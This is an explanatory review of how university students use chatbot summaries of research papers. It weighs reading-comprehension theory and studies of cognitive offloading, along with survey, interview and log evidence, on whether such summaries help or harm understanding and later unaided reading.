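# Students who have chatbots summarise research papers: effects on comprehension and writing

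## What students hand over when a chatbot summarises a paper

In a research paper, researchers tell other specialists what they asked, how they studied it, what they found and how sure they are of it. University students have to read papers for coursework, literature reviews and their first research projects, and many find them difficult. Students can avoid this difficulty by using chatbots such as ChatGPT. These run on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce fluent prose, and they accept whole documents. A student uploads the file or pastes in the text, asks for the main points and gets an answer within seconds. That answer is an AI summary, a shortened version of a text, written by a language model at a reader's request.

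Teachers and researchers disagree about how chatbot summaries affect students. They disagree about whether a student who has read only the summary understands the study, and about how well that student will later read another paper, perhaps without help, and write essays that draw on both.

In *Relying on LLMs*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) went through 50 chat logs with the 16 computer science students, from undergraduates to doctoral students, who had produced them. Five had used a chatbot to condense information, mainly papers. Three of these asked for a paper's contributions, methods and results, and one explained that "LLMs can understand an entire paper in just a few seconds". The other two were looking for research ideas. All five described the summary as material for their own thinking, though the researchers did not test what they had understood. The six instructors in the study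 broadly accepted summarising, but five of them strongly opposed chatbot-written essays.

### Why papers are hard for newcomers

Vocabulary is the most obvious obstacle. For *Insights on biology student motivations and challenges*, Howard, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) held focus groups with 11 students at a regional US university. Jargon accounted for 42 per cent of the comments about why the students got lost in papers. One student could manage one or two ambiguous terms by looking them up, but not nineteen alongside nine graphs. Another needed two hours to read five pages. Abbreviations make papers harder still. *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature* gives the example of "UA", which has 18 different meanings in medicine.

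Methods sections are harder still. Hubbard and Dunbar (2017) surveyed undergraduates and researchers in the biological sciences at Cambridge for *Perceptions of scientific research literature and strategies for reading papers*. Around 90 per cent of respondents at every career stage found abstracts and introductions easy to read, but 29 per cent of second-year students, 24 per cent of third-years and 81 per cent of PhD students said the same of methods sections. Some of that jump must be selection, since students who strongly dislike methods sections seldom start a doctorate. Undergraduates ranked the abstract, which is the part an AI summary most resembles, as the most important for understanding a paper, while researchers ranked the figures and tables highest.

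Authors also leave out background that their colleagues share. *A ChatGPT Assisted Reading Protocol for Undergraduate Research Students* describes students who join a biophysics laboratory and encounter unfamiliar terms, concepts, methods and format all at once. Authors use words such as "may" and "suggest" to show how far the evidence goes, and a newcomer who overlooks these words comes away with a stronger claim than the authors made.

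The prose of research papers has been getting harder to read for a long time. *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time* (Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues, 2017) found a steady decline in readability across 709,577 abstracts from 1881 to 2015. In ophthalmology, however, readability rose slowly from 2000 until October 2023 and then fell sharply, according to *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023*, which covers 198,201 abstracts. Readability formulas mostly measure the length of words and sentences, so a short sentence about an unfamiliar technique can score as easy even though it is hard to understand.

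### What the tools offer

Research papers usually come with a summary, the abstract, but it doesn't suit every reader. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed six graduate researchers for *TreeReader*, and many complained that abstracts and conclusions missed the information they needed. Five of the six used language models for summaries, mostly of papers outside their own field. Abstracts are also written for specialists. In *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?*, Nelson (2026) tried the AI summaries on bioRxiv, a site where biologists post papers before formal publication. For one paper on proteins, the abstract had 219 words, the "Expert" AI summary 107 and the "General" one 88. Nelson, who works in computing and last studied biology at school, found both AI versions easier than the abstract, but admitted that he had nothing to judge their quality against. Students often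 have the same problem, since the readers who most need a summary are usually the least able to check it.

Summarising tools are cheap and easy to get. Google's Gemini Notebook is free for schools and universities that use its education software. According to Google's *Understand anything with Gemini Notebook* (2026), it can turn uploaded documents into quizzes, spoken discussions between two AI hosts, and answers that cite the source. An earlier Google page, *NotebookLM is your personal AI-powered research and thinking partner*, lists academic papers as suitable uploads and offers an automatic summary. Publishers also provide summaries. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society with a large digital library, offers AI summaries of up to 100 words in search results and up to 400 on article pages, according to the University of Latvia Library's *ACM Digital Library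 AI Summary and AI Podcasts*. In December 2025 the ACM's site showed these by default in place of the authors' abstracts. Nelson, who sits on the digital library's board, reports that the abstracts returned soon after authors complained.

OpenAI's advice to academics, *Read Papers, Proposals, and Reports Faster with ChatGPT* (2026), recommends a summary when a reader needs the gist quickly, wants to decide whether a paper deserves a closer look, has several documents to compare, or is preparing for a discussion. The sample prompt asks for the key findings and main arguments in ten bullet points or fewer, then for what the author claims most strongly, what evidence that claim depends on, and what the reader should study closely before relying on the summary. OpenAI calls the result a "first-pass map" and warns readers to go to the document itself before they cite it, base a decision on it,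 or interpret it when the stakes are high.

This advice is sensible for a researcher, who can tell when something is missing from the map, but a second-year student often can't, and the prompt lets the chatbot choose which passages need checking. The exception for citations also covers most papers that students read for essays, because they usually intend to cite them.

### Substitute, preview and supporting use

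Students can use a chatbot to replace, preview or support their reading of a paper. In substitute use, the student reads the AI summary instead of the paper. In preview use, the student reads the summary first to decide whether or how to read the paper. Most of OpenAI's advice describes this use. Previewing predates chatbots, and one student in Howard and colleagues' focus groups praised a teacher who summed up an article in a couple of sentences before the class read it. In supporting use, the student reads the paper and asks the chatbot to explain terms, passages or methods along the way.

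All three can involve cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid to reduce the mental work a task requires, but they offload different work. A student who asks what a statistical test does still has to follow the paper's argument, whereas one who reads only the summary relies on the chatbot to select what matters and cannot check that selection against the paper.

Students can use the same prompt to preview a paper or to substitute for reading it. The difference is whether they then open the paper, which a chat log may not show. A student who drops a paper because the summary shows it is irrelevant has still used the preview properly. It is a problem if a student reads only the summary and then writes about the paper as if they had read it.

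### Three levels of understanding

The construction-integration model is a widely used account of what understanding a text involves, and it can help identify what a summary reader might miss. It goes back to *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension* (Kintsch, 1988) and distinguishes three levels at which a reader can hold a text in mind.

The lowest level of a reader's memory of a text is its exact wording, which fades almost at once. According to the psychologists Graesser and Zwaan, readers mostly keep the exact words of only the latest clause. The next level is the textbase, the ideas the text states, linked to one another but without their original wording. The highest level is the situation model, the reader's mental picture of what the text is about, which combines the stated ideas with what the reader already knew.

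Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, illustrate the difference between a textbase and a situation model with two sentences from a teaching text about the heart. Blood can flow from the upper chambers into the lower ones through openings in the walls between them, and these openings are valves because they open in one direction, like trapdoors. A reader with a good textbase can repeat this and say that the passage was about valves, but cannot correctly infer how the heart works without also recalling how the chambers lie, from earlier in the text or from school. A reader with a situation model could work out that blood flows back when a valve fails to close, but a reader with only a textbase could not.

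Kintsch and Rawson further divide the textbase into a microstructure, the network of individual ideas, and a macrostructure, the main topics and how they relate. An AI summary supplies the macrostructure and drops most of the microstructure. This helps readers who cannot find the big picture, a common complaint in the focus groups. But readers still have to build the situation model themselves, and they may need the missing details to do so.

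Tests of reading follow the same division. Literal comprehension is knowing what the text states. Inferential comprehension is linking parts of a text to each other and to prior knowledge, and judging its claims. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues built their experiment with English school pupils around this distinction. Their literal questions tested the wording and the textbase, and their inferential questions tested the situation model. Not all researchers are this explicit, and *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* points out that tests based on different theories of comprehension can measure different mental skills under the same name. Two experiments can therefore report different effects on "comprehension" simply because they asked different kinds of question.

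### An invented example

The following results paragraph, of about 120 words, is invented, and so are the study and its numbers.

> We randomly assigned 84 students to wear amber or clear glasses for two hours before bed over two weeks. In their sleep diaries, students with amber glasses reported falling asleep in 24 minutes on average, against 35 minutes for students with clear glasses (p = .01). Wrist monitors, which 61 of the students wore, showed a smaller difference of 3 minutes, which was not significant (p = .41). Students could see the colour of their lenses, and the recruitment poster had mentioned that blue light delays sleep. Our findings suggest that amber lenses may help students fall asleep faster, but a trial with monitors for every participant would need to confirm this.

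The p values give the probability of a difference at least this large if the lenses had no effect, so .01 would be surprising and .41 would not. A chatbot might plausibly produce this summary, also invented:

> In a two-week randomised trial with 84 students, those who wore amber glasses before bed reported falling asleep 11 minutes sooner than those who wore clear ones. Amber lenses may therefore help students fall asleep faster.

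Now put three questions to a reader:

1. How much sooner did the students with amber glasses report falling asleep?
2. What did the wrist monitors show?
3. What in the study gives reason to suspect that the students' expectations, and not the lenses, produced the result in the diaries?

Question 1 is literal, and the summary contains the answer, with the subtraction already done. Question 2 is also literal, but only the paragraph contains the answer. Question 3 is inferential. The reader has to connect the gap between diaries and monitors with the visible lenses and the poster. The reader also has to know that people who expect an effect tend to report one, since the paragraph never mentions expectations.

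The summary is accurate and keeps the hedge; its problem is omission. Real AI summaries vary a good deal in accuracy, but that is a separate problem. An experienced reader might still notice the word "reported" and wonder about expectations, but a newcomer has little reason to. However, a newcomer who gives up halfway through the original paragraph because of the p values may learn less than the summary would have taught. It is fairer to compare the summary with what that student would have learned from the paper alone, which can be much less than the paper contains.

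The example also shows that an experiment's result depends heavily on the choice of questions. An experimenter who asked only questions like the first would conclude that the summary is as good as the paper and much quicker to read.

### Effect sizes and kinds of test

Researchers usually report the difference between two groups of readers as an effect size, written d or given in SD. It is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. In the experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues, pupils scored an average of 4.89 out of 12 on inferential questions about a passage they had studied by taking notes, and 4.00 on one they had studied with a chatbot. The standard deviations were 2.52 and 2.44, or about 2.48 combined, so the effect size is 0.89 divided by 2.48, or 0.36. If scores follow a bell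 curve, the average score after note-taking is higher than about 64 per cent of scores after chatbot use. With no effect, it would be higher than 50 per cent.

Kreijkes and colleagues reported an effect size (d) of 0.38. Because each pupil had studied one passage each way, they divided by the spread of the differences within pupils. The two methods nearly agree here, but they can differ. The spread also depends on who takes part. In a group of very similar pupils, with a standard deviation of 1.2, the same 0.89-point difference would give a d of 0.74. Effect sizes make different tests roughly comparable, but it is wise not to rely on the second decimal.

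When and how students take a test matters as much as its questions. A test straight after reading measures what they have just grasped, including what they will soon forget, while a test days or weeks later measures what they retain. Kreijkes and colleagues waited three days, long enough to test long-term memory but not so long that most pupils would score near zero.

An unaided test is one that participants take without AI after a period in which some of them could use it. If students keep the chatbot during the test, a high score may show only that the chatbot is good at the task, and Kreijkes and colleagues caution that several earlier experiments allowed this. With the invented paper attached, a chatbot could probably answer all three questions for a student who had never opened it. An unaided test can also be delayed, but it must use a new text to provide evidence about whether students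 who rely on summaries can still read the next paper by themselves.

Most of the texts in these experiments are much easier than research papers. Kreijkes and colleagues gave pupils aged 14 and 15 history passages of about 385 words. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used texts closer to university reading, at 1,248 to 1,382 words and a late-undergraduate level, but they were specially written to require no prior knowledge. A college student can read one in about five minutes. The student in the focus group who spent two hours on five pages had much stronger reasons to ask for a summary.

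## The arguments for and against letting a machine do the reading

Most objections to substitute use come down to one argument, which would hold even if every summary were accurate:

1. Readers come to understand a text by making their own inferences about it.
2. A summary removes most of the occasions for making them.
3. People get better at reading papers only by reading papers.
4. A student who habitually reads summaries instead will therefore understand those papers less well and find the next one harder to read unaided.

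Marc Watkins, in *No One is Talking About AI's Impact on Reading*, considers using AI uncritically for reading far more dangerous to learning than using it for writing. Enthusiasts often answer that summaries save time. In Crooked Timber's *The text is not the product*, an academic describes a dean who told a meeting that students could have AI summarise "500 pages of text". The academic wondered why an employer would want graduates who had read only the summary. Better arguments for summaries than saving time are that novices get lost in papers, some students cannot easily read the original, and researchers don't read every paper in full either.

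### Inference and levels of processing

Readers must make inferences to build a situation model, and an older theory suggests that this work also helps them remember. In 1972 the psychologists Fergus Craik and Robert Lockhart proposed that people remember things better the more deeply they process them, an idea called levels of processing. Thinking about what a word means is deeper processing than noticing how it looks. Three years later Craik and Endel Tulving showed people single words and asked whether each was in capital letters, rhymed with another word or fitted into a sentence. In a surprise memory test, people recognised far more of the words whose meaning they had needed to consider.

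A student can think hard about a summary too, so this finding alone doesn't count against summaries. The generation effect is more relevant. People tend to remember an answer better if they produced it than if they read it. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which people filled in the missing letters of a word, or the last word of "The doctor looked at the time on his". It also cites a meta-analysis that pooled 86 studies and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. If this carried over to papers, a student who worked out that expectations might explain the amber glasses result would remember the point better than one who read it in a summary. But working that out is much more complex than filling in "watch", and the effect was larger for simple tasks.

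Studying a summary can teach students more than studying the full text. *A comparison of texts and their summaries* (Reder and Anderson, 1980) compared chapters from college textbooks with summaries of their main points. People who studied the summaries did better after 20 minutes, after a week and after 6 to 12 months. They did better both on questions taken directly from the text and on questions that required them to combine facts. They also learned new, related material more easily afterwards. The summaries kept their advantage even when the main points in the chapters were underlined.

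Readers can make inferences from a summary, but how much they lose depends on what it leaves out. Much of the detail in a textbook illustrates points the chapter makes anyway, whereas the detail in a research paper is often the evidence. A reader whose summary omits the wrist monitors in the sleep study loses the best reason to doubt its conclusion. Reder and Anderson tested inference by having people combine facts they had studied, so their questions could not detect this loss.

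Who writes the summary also seems to matter less than teachers might expect, provided the student has read the text. In five experiments for *Does Writing Summaries Improve Memory for Text?*, Spirgel and Delaney (2014) found that people remembered the items they included in their summaries better than those they left out, but found no evidence that writing a summary was better than studying the text again. A student who reads a paper twice and then asks a chatbot for a summary to file away may therefore lose very little.

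### What offloading does to memory

Cognitive offloading long predates chatbots. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* includes setting an alarm to avoid burning a cake among its everyday examples. The cake turns out better, but the person gets no practice at remembering to take it out of the oven.

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) measured this drawback in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*. They had 172 students in Tübingen copy arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet. The students could see only the original or their copy at any one time, but could switch between them as often as they liked. A student who switched constantly would hardly have to remember anything. Half of the students had to wait two seconds each time they opened the original. This group switched less and memorised more. Their copying suffered, but they did better when later asked, without warning,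 to rebuild the arrangements from memory.

In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the memory test in advance, and offloading still harmed their memory. In a third, they forced some participants to offload as much as possible. Those who knew about the test made up for almost all of the loss, apparently because they used the effort they had saved to learn the pictures.

The third experiment gives defenders of summaries some support, since a student who means to learn from a summary might do the same. But everyone in the copying task had to handle every picture, whereas someone who reads only a summary never sees the material it omits. Determination can help a student remember what the summary contains, but it can't help with omitted details such as the wrist monitors unless the student goes on to read the paper.

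### Practice and desirable difficulties

The claim that students need practice on real papers often draws on the idea of desirable difficulties, which the psychologist Robert Bjork put forward in the 1990s. These are conditions that make learning slower or more awkward but help it last. Testing oneself is the standard example. In experiments that Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke published in 2006, students who reread a passage remembered more of it after five minutes than students who tried to recall it instead, but less after a week. Chen and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of this testing effect, with average effects of 0.50 and 0.56 standard deviations.

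If reading a summary is like rereading, which feels easy and works well for a few minutes, a test straight afterwards will overstate how much students will remember later. But the experiments on rereading concern memory for a text that people have already studied. They don't show that struggling with one paper makes a student better at reading another, and the argument against summaries depends on that claim.

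Shanahan (2026), in *AI and the Teaching of Reading Comprehension Part 2*, starts from the principle that "Nobody can learn for you" and argues that pupils improve by working through challenging texts with a teacher's help. Simplifying a text may help them understand it, but it also removes the syntax, vocabulary and structure that they need to learn to handle. Shanahan wants AI to assist the teacher rather than the reader, for example by picking out the sentences most likely to confuse a class. He is writing about schoolchildren reading Kipling, but his reasoning partly applies to research papers, since nobody learns to read a methods section without reading one. It doesn't establish how many methods sections a student needs to read, or whether a chatbot's explanations would spoil the practice.

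The argument also assumes that occasional use turns into a habit. Research on reminders provides some evidence for this. According to *Get the unbalance right*, people tend to offload more than they need to, and offload more if they have previously been free to do so. People with lower ability or less confidence in their own performance are also more inclined to offload. If students treat summaries like reminders, the weakest readers will practise least. But setting a reminder takes seconds and reading a paper can take hours, so students have much more reason to offload the reading, whatever their habits.

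### Bradford's case for struggling with the paper

In the 2026 essay *'Friction-maxxing' in school*, Nora Bradford argues that undergraduates and their teachers should not use language models to read and summarise papers. Bradford has a doctorate in cognitive science and lectures in the Critical Writing Program at the University of Pennsylvania, according to The Transmitter's contributor page. "Friction-maxxing" is slang for deliberately choosing inconvenience, such as walking to the shop instead of ordering a delivery. Bradford recommends that students work through unfamiliar, jargon-filled papers themselves, partly because the struggle shows them what they don't know.

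In one of Bradford's seminars, first-year students choose a topic, explore the research and write a short paper. One student thought he already knew quite a bit about his topic, but after reading one or two papers he realised how much he didn't know. He described this as the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know little about a subject to overrate their knowledge. Bradford suspects that the student might have missed this "rude awakening" if a language model had translated the papers for him.

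This is a claim about metacomprehension, a reader's judgement of how well they have understood a text. One student's story can't establish it, and he might have learned the same humility from summaries of several papers that disagreed. A related claim has better support. Anderson and Thiede (2008), in *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?*, studied readers who wrote their own summaries, some straight after reading and some after a delay. Those who waited relied more on the gist of the text when they judged their understanding, and judged it more accurately. This suggests that trying to summarise a paper from memory can expose gaps that a ready-made summary would hide. But struggling with jargon is a different exercise, and a beginner who understands almost nothing may learn only that the paper is hard.

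Bradford's seminars supplement the paper with textbooks, popular science articles from reliable outlets and the expert commentaries that *Nature* and *Science* publish alongside new research. Bradford reports that students who switch between popular articles and papers tend to gain a broad view of the field and the ability to examine particular findings closely. The class also uses the original wording of papers to discuss how scientists give credit and why they build an argument around a consensus instead of one result.

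Several of these alternatives are also summaries. A newcomer can learn from a commentary in *Nature* what a paper found and why it matters, often more fully than from a chatbot, so Bradford's approach leaves students plenty of room to use human-written summaries as a preview of the paper. Bradford also accepts that language models could help to explain a complex concept if teachers guide their use and students know enough to check the answers, and objects mainly to using chatbot summaries as a substitute for reading the paper.

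### When a paper is too difficult to learn from

Some students may find the struggle that Bradford recommends too much for them. Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s, explains why. Working memory, where people hold what they are thinking about, has room for only a few new items at a time. Knowledge in long-term memory eases this limit by letting people treat a familiar combination of items as one. In an example from Chen and colleagues, who include Sweller, a beginner reading the equation 2x + 5 = 3 has to keep track of a dozen or more symbols and relations at once, while an expert recognises one familiar problem. Element interactivity, their term for how much a person must keep track of at once, therefore depends on the learner as well as the text.

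The same is true of the sentence about wrist monitors in the invented sleep study. A sleep researcher sees at once that the monitors did not confirm the diaries, but a newcomer has to work out what the monitors measure, why only 61 of the 84 students wore them, what p = .41 means and how 3 minutes compares with the 11 in the diaries.

Chen and colleagues argue that extra difficulty becomes undesirable when the material already fills working memory. In their geometry experiments, novices learned formulae better by generating them, but learned to use the formulae better by studying worked examples (problems with complete solutions). More expert students benefited from generating in both cases. Primary school pupils learning to read a bus timetable also did better with extra worked examples than with practice problems. In a study of faulty electrical circuits, students did equally well with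 both methods at first, but those who had studied worked examples did better on a delayed test, which is evidence against the assumption that difficulty always helps in the long run.

Bus timetables differ from research papers, and Sweller has an obvious stake in the theory, but it is still a serious objection to the idea that a struggling student must be learning. It is less clear whether it favours AI summaries, because a worked example shows every step, whereas a summary usually gives the result and drops the steps. The closest equivalent to a worked example would be a paper's original results paragraph with a note on what each sentence contributes. A chatbot can write those notes, but reading them alongside the paper is supporting use.

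Cognitive load theorists also separate intrinsic load, which comes from the ideas themselves, from extraneous load, caused by poor presentation. An unexplained abbreviation adds extraneous load. The conflict between diaries and monitors adds intrinsic load, and a student who avoids it has missed the point of the study. Critics of AI in education draw a similar distinction. In *Friction Worth Keeping*, Heiss (2026) separates incidental, frustrating friction from the kind that develops skill and judgement. In Electronic Book Review's *Does Education Really Require the F-Word?*, the test for effort spent learning a tool is whether the skill carries over to anything else. By that test, a student should learn what a p value is but can safely ask a chatbot to decode one laboratory's private abbreviation.

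### Readers with less access to the text

Some difficulties in reading a paper have little to do with the science. A student reading in a second language may give so much attention to grammar that little is left for the argument. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on students with disabilities. In one study, students with visual and hearing impairments often relied on AI for reading and writing, and used ChatGPT to summarise texts and manage problems with language. In another, students with conditions such as ADHD, dyslexia and autism commonly turned to it when they had trouble sustaining attention or organising their thoughts. This is evidence that students want the help, but it doesn't show how much they understood afterwards.

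For these students, the realistic alternative to a summary may be giving up on the paper, which makes it easier to defend reading the summary instead. But translation, reading aloud and explanations of difficult passages can also make the paper accessible, and they keep the evidence that a summary would cut. Al-Refai and colleagues mention a dyslexic student who wondered how far people still need to learn spelling when AI can correct it. That is a fair question about spelling, but the same argument is harder to make about judging evidence when the course is meant to teach that skill.

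### When delegation is reasonable

Researchers also skim, and it is reasonable for them to look through fifty abstracts to find three papers worth reading. *Creative Reading* (Liu, Abowitz and colleagues, 2026) offers two questions for deciding when such shortcuts are reasonable. The first is whether a tool substitutes for reading, by doing the work itself, or scaffolds it, by supporting a reader who still does the work. An AI summary can substitute for reading, while ScholarPhi, which shows definitions of terms inside a paper, scaffolds it. The second is whether the purpose is transmission, where the reader wants to carry information away, or transformation, where the reading is supposed to change how the person reads and thinks.

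They argue that delegating reading is useful when nobody needs to engage with the text directly, such as when checking a fact or finding a definition. They also accept that busy readers can use summaries to decide which texts deserve closer attention, so long as the reader remains responsible for the interpretation. They warn about "reading to discard", in which someone extracts what is useful from a document and throws the rest away, as people do with their post. A tool that finds definitions can also let a researcher cite a paper without reading it, or a student write an essay about a novel from summaries.

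*Creative Reading* is a conceptual paper that draws on literary theory and software design. It contains no experiment, but it helps explain why students and teachers can disagree about the same summary. A student with an essay due may want only transmission, while the teacher may have assigned the paper so that the student would learn to read papers. The summary can then serve the student's purpose well but do very little for the teacher's.

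The comparison with expert skimming also has a weakness, because newcomers are worse at noticing what an abstract leaves out. Myers (2026), in *How AI is quietly distorting academic enquiry*, worries that even when students use summaries as starting points, they may skip comparing and evaluating sources, which universities want them to practise. That worry is reasonable if students use the summary to decide which papers to open, but much weaker when the teacher has already assigned the paper and the student goes on to read it.

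### What each side predicts

The two sides make different predictions, but those predictions overlap more than readers might expect from the debate. The table compares students who read only an AI summary with students who read the paper.

| | Case against substitute use | Case for summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Weak readers | They may gain at first, but lose most over time because they most need the practice. | They gain most, because the paper overloads them. |
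| Strong readers | They lose detail and the inferences they would have drawn from it. | They gain little beyond time, and may lose detail. |
| Delayed tests | Summary readers fall further behind as days pass. | Their advantage on the main points lasts. |
| Later unaided reading | Habitual users read new papers less well. | They do no worse, and background knowledge may help them with papers on the same subject. |

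Both sides accept that strong readers may understand less from a summary, so results from these readers can't resolve much of the disagreement. Al-Refai and colleagues cite an experiment in which skilled readers understood original texts more accurately than AI summaries. A delayed test is more informative, but only if it includes questions about evidence the summary left out as well as about the main points.

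The sharpest disagreement is over whether summaries leave weak readers less prepared to read the next paper. Suppose these students learn more from summaries than from papers at the start of a term. If they can read a new paper at the end of the term as well as similar classmates who struggled through the originals, that would cast doubt on the claim that students need the practice. If they have fallen behind those classmates, the summaries helped with each assignment but left them less able to read papers themselves, and an experiment that lasted one afternoon would have shown only the benefit.

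## What surveys, interviews and logs show about how students use summaries

The argument about practice matters only if students often read summaries instead of the papers. Surveys show that asking for summaries is very common, but few include a question about whether the student then opened the paper.

### How many students ask for summaries

The best British figures come from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank that has surveyed undergraduates about generative AI every year since 2024. For *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), a polling company questioned 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025. The students picked from a list everything they had "ever done" with generative AI to prepare assessed work, and 49 per cent chose "Used AI to summarise a relevant article". Only getting concepts explained was more common, at 61 per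 cent. The figure for summarising was 24 per cent in the 2024 survey and 47 per cent in 2025, so the rapid growth seems to be over. Half of the students in the 2026 survey considered using AI to summarise an article acceptable, about as many as had done it.

Because the question says "ever", a student who tried it once counts the same as one who does it every week, and "article" could mean a newspaper article. The wording also covers all three uses, so a student who summarised ten papers to choose two and then read both carefully would give the same answer as one who read none of them.

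The survey also asked about AI use for any purpose that academic year, and 38 per cent chose "Summarising, note-taking or quizzing university textbooks". That answer combines three activities and gives as its example Kortext, a company that sponsors the survey.

The survey's closest measure of substitute use is a question about how students combine AI with traditional sources, such as textbooks, webpages and lecture notes. Eight per cent said they mostly used AI and rarely used traditional sources, and another 29 per cent said they used both but AI more. The first group probably includes many students who habitually read summaries, but the question was about studying in general, so a student could be in that group without ever having a chatbot summarise a paper.

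American figures are harder to use. eWeek's *85% of Students Now Use AI, Calling It a '24/7 Tutor'* reports that 85 per cent of students in one survey had used AI for coursework in the past year. The five most common uses were brainstorming, asking it questions as they would a tutor, studying for exams, editing and searching for information. Summarising readings isn't among them, but students who had a chapter summarised before an exam could have counted that as studying.

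*Reading at university in the time of GenAI* (Corbin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports a small Australian survey that asked directly about assigned reading, with answers from 101 undergraduates taking philosophy at three universities. Just over half had used generative AI to engage with their readings, but only 20 per cent did so frequently or very frequently. International students used it far more. Only one of the 17 had never used it for their readings, compared with 45 of the 84 domestic students. Fewer than one in six of the students who received the survey replied, and the tools have improved a great deal since, so the difference between the groups is more informative than the overall percentage.

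### Why students ask for them

Students cite lack of time as an obstacle to reading more often than difficulty. In the Australian survey, 66 per cent said that it got in the way of their readings, twice as many as found the readings too complicated. Most students (79 per cent) still agreed that it was important to complete them.

The British students gave similar reasons for using AI in their studies generally. The two most common were improving the quality of their work (47 per cent) and saving time (45 per cent). Nineteen per cent said they used AI because they learned more with it, while 20 per cent said that learning more without it was a reason not to use it. One student told Stephenson and Armstrong that quick summaries of dense readings left more time for critical analysis. Another liked spending less time on textbooks because it meant "a better social life".

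Corbin and a larger team have since interviewed 24 philosophy undergraduates about how they use AI with course texts. According to Future Campus' *AI OK For Some Philosophy Students* (2026), some used summaries in place of the texts when they were short of time or had not done the reading before a class. Others used them as a briefing on a text they also read, which saved them from reading it in full several times. Students also asked for help with old-fashioned vocabulary and dense prose, and some worked out their own interpretation before comparing it with the chatbot's. Future Campus takes this as good news for anyone who feared that students had stopped reading. The interviews show that some students use AI carefully, but 24 volunteers can't show how common this is, and students have some reason to make their study habits sound better when talking to an academic.

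The same student may use summaries differently from one week to the next. *From Reading Alone to Reading-with-AI*, which draws on surveys, interviews and diagrams of the reading process from 31 undergraduates, describes students who decide how to read based on the page count, their free time, their energy and how important the text seems. They also set limits on their own AI use and adjust them. Dividing students into those who read and those who don't may therefore be a mistake, since any student may well read a summary instead of the paper when the paper is long and they are short of time or energy.

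Medical students in London also wanted to save time. Alazzawi and Lam (2026), in *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students*, interviewed 15 students at two medical schools. All 15 used ChatGPT to summarise topics, but only seven used it to summarise articles or research. Summarising a topic means asking for an overview of, say, heart failure, rather than of a particular paper. A survey question about "summarising" alone would count both uses.

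One of the London students liked being able to "spend less time reading tons of papers" to find an answer. *Creative Reading* calls this reading for transmission, and a summary suits it fairly well if the answer is right. But all 15 students had received inaccurate answers, and nine said it was hard to trust ChatGPT without already knowing something about the subject. Eight worried that they relied on it too much. One objected that language models skip critical appraisal, which means judging how far to trust a study. Medical students need to learn this, and they can't practise it on a summary that leaves out the methods.

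Readers who know the paper can judge the summary much better. Lin, Wei and Lu (*Evaluating L2 Learners' Experience with GenAI-Powered Academic Reading Tool in Higher Education*, 2025) gave twelve postgraduate translation students at a university in South China five research articles to read in their second language. After each article, the students read an AI-generated report that contained its main points and comments on its reliability. They then wrote journal entries about the experience and rated the reports from 1 to 6. The reports scored 4.17 for helping the students evaluate evidence, but 2.00 for comparing the findings with other research and 1.75 for understanding the theoretical framework.

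One of these students noticed that a report wrongly criticised a study for ignoring the effect of stress on interpreting. A student who had read only the report would probably have repeated the criticism in an essay. The tool ran on an early version of ChatGPT, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a student still has to know the article to catch one. The researchers told everyone to read the article first, so the ratings come from unusually well-prepared users and provide little evidence about students who use a report instead of reading the article.

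### What 15 students typed over eight weeks

Logs record what students typed, whereas interviews and surveys depend on what students remember and are willing to admit. Fu, Wester and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regulated Reading with AI Support*, collected logs from 15 undergraduates on an introductory AI course at a large public US university. The readings included academic papers, industry reports, book chapters and news articles, mostly between 5 and 20 pages long. For each reading, students could submit either a written reflection of 200 to 500 words or a log of a conversation with a chatbot about it, and everyone in the class chose the chatbot.

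The assignment required at least three prompts per reading, and in 72 per cent of the 239 sessions students wrote exactly three. Students asked for a summary in 30 per cent of the 838 prompts, an inference, such as the implications of a finding, in 23 per cent, and an explanation in 22 per cent. They asked the chatbot to evaluate the reading's evidence or credibility in only 5 per cent, and to define a word in just 2 per cent. The last figure is surprising because the biology students in Howard and colleagues' focus groups complained so much about jargon, though students who start from a summary may encounter less of it.

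Ninety per cent of students' first prompts asked for a summary, an explanation or the location of something in the text. By the third prompt, nearly half asked for reasoning that went beyond the text. Fu and colleagues interpret this as a natural progression towards deeper thinking, which most students cut short by stopping at the required minimum of three prompts. The assignment could also explain the shift, because students who had already received a summary needed something else to ask about in their two remaining prompts, and the assignment page suggested analysing implications. Students who went on past the third prompt mostly returned to asking what the text said, and often finished by requesting the key points again.

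The mix of prompts hardly changed over the eight weeks. Students who relied heavily on summaries and explanations in the first four weeks tended to do so in the last four too. The mix varied much more between students, with prompts about what the text said making up 24 per cent of one student's total and 86 per cent of another's. *Supporting Students' Reading and Cognition with AI* (2025), an earlier analysis of 124 sessions, found that students drifted towards more passive reading over several weeks, but it classified prompts differently. Neither result shows whether occasional use becomes a habit. Most of the 15 students had used chatbots for more than a year before the course began, so any habit could already have formed.

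Some students did what Fu and colleagues call reading "through AI". They asked the chatbot to define terms from its summary, or asked whether the article mentioned a topic instead of looking for it themselves. One student had ChatGPT break an article into nine points, then asked for more detail on the three that seemed most interesting. This resembles preview use, except that the student returns to the chatbot instead of the article. Someone who had read the invented summary of the sleep study could ask many questions like this without learning about the wrist monitors, unless they asked how the researchers had measured sleep.

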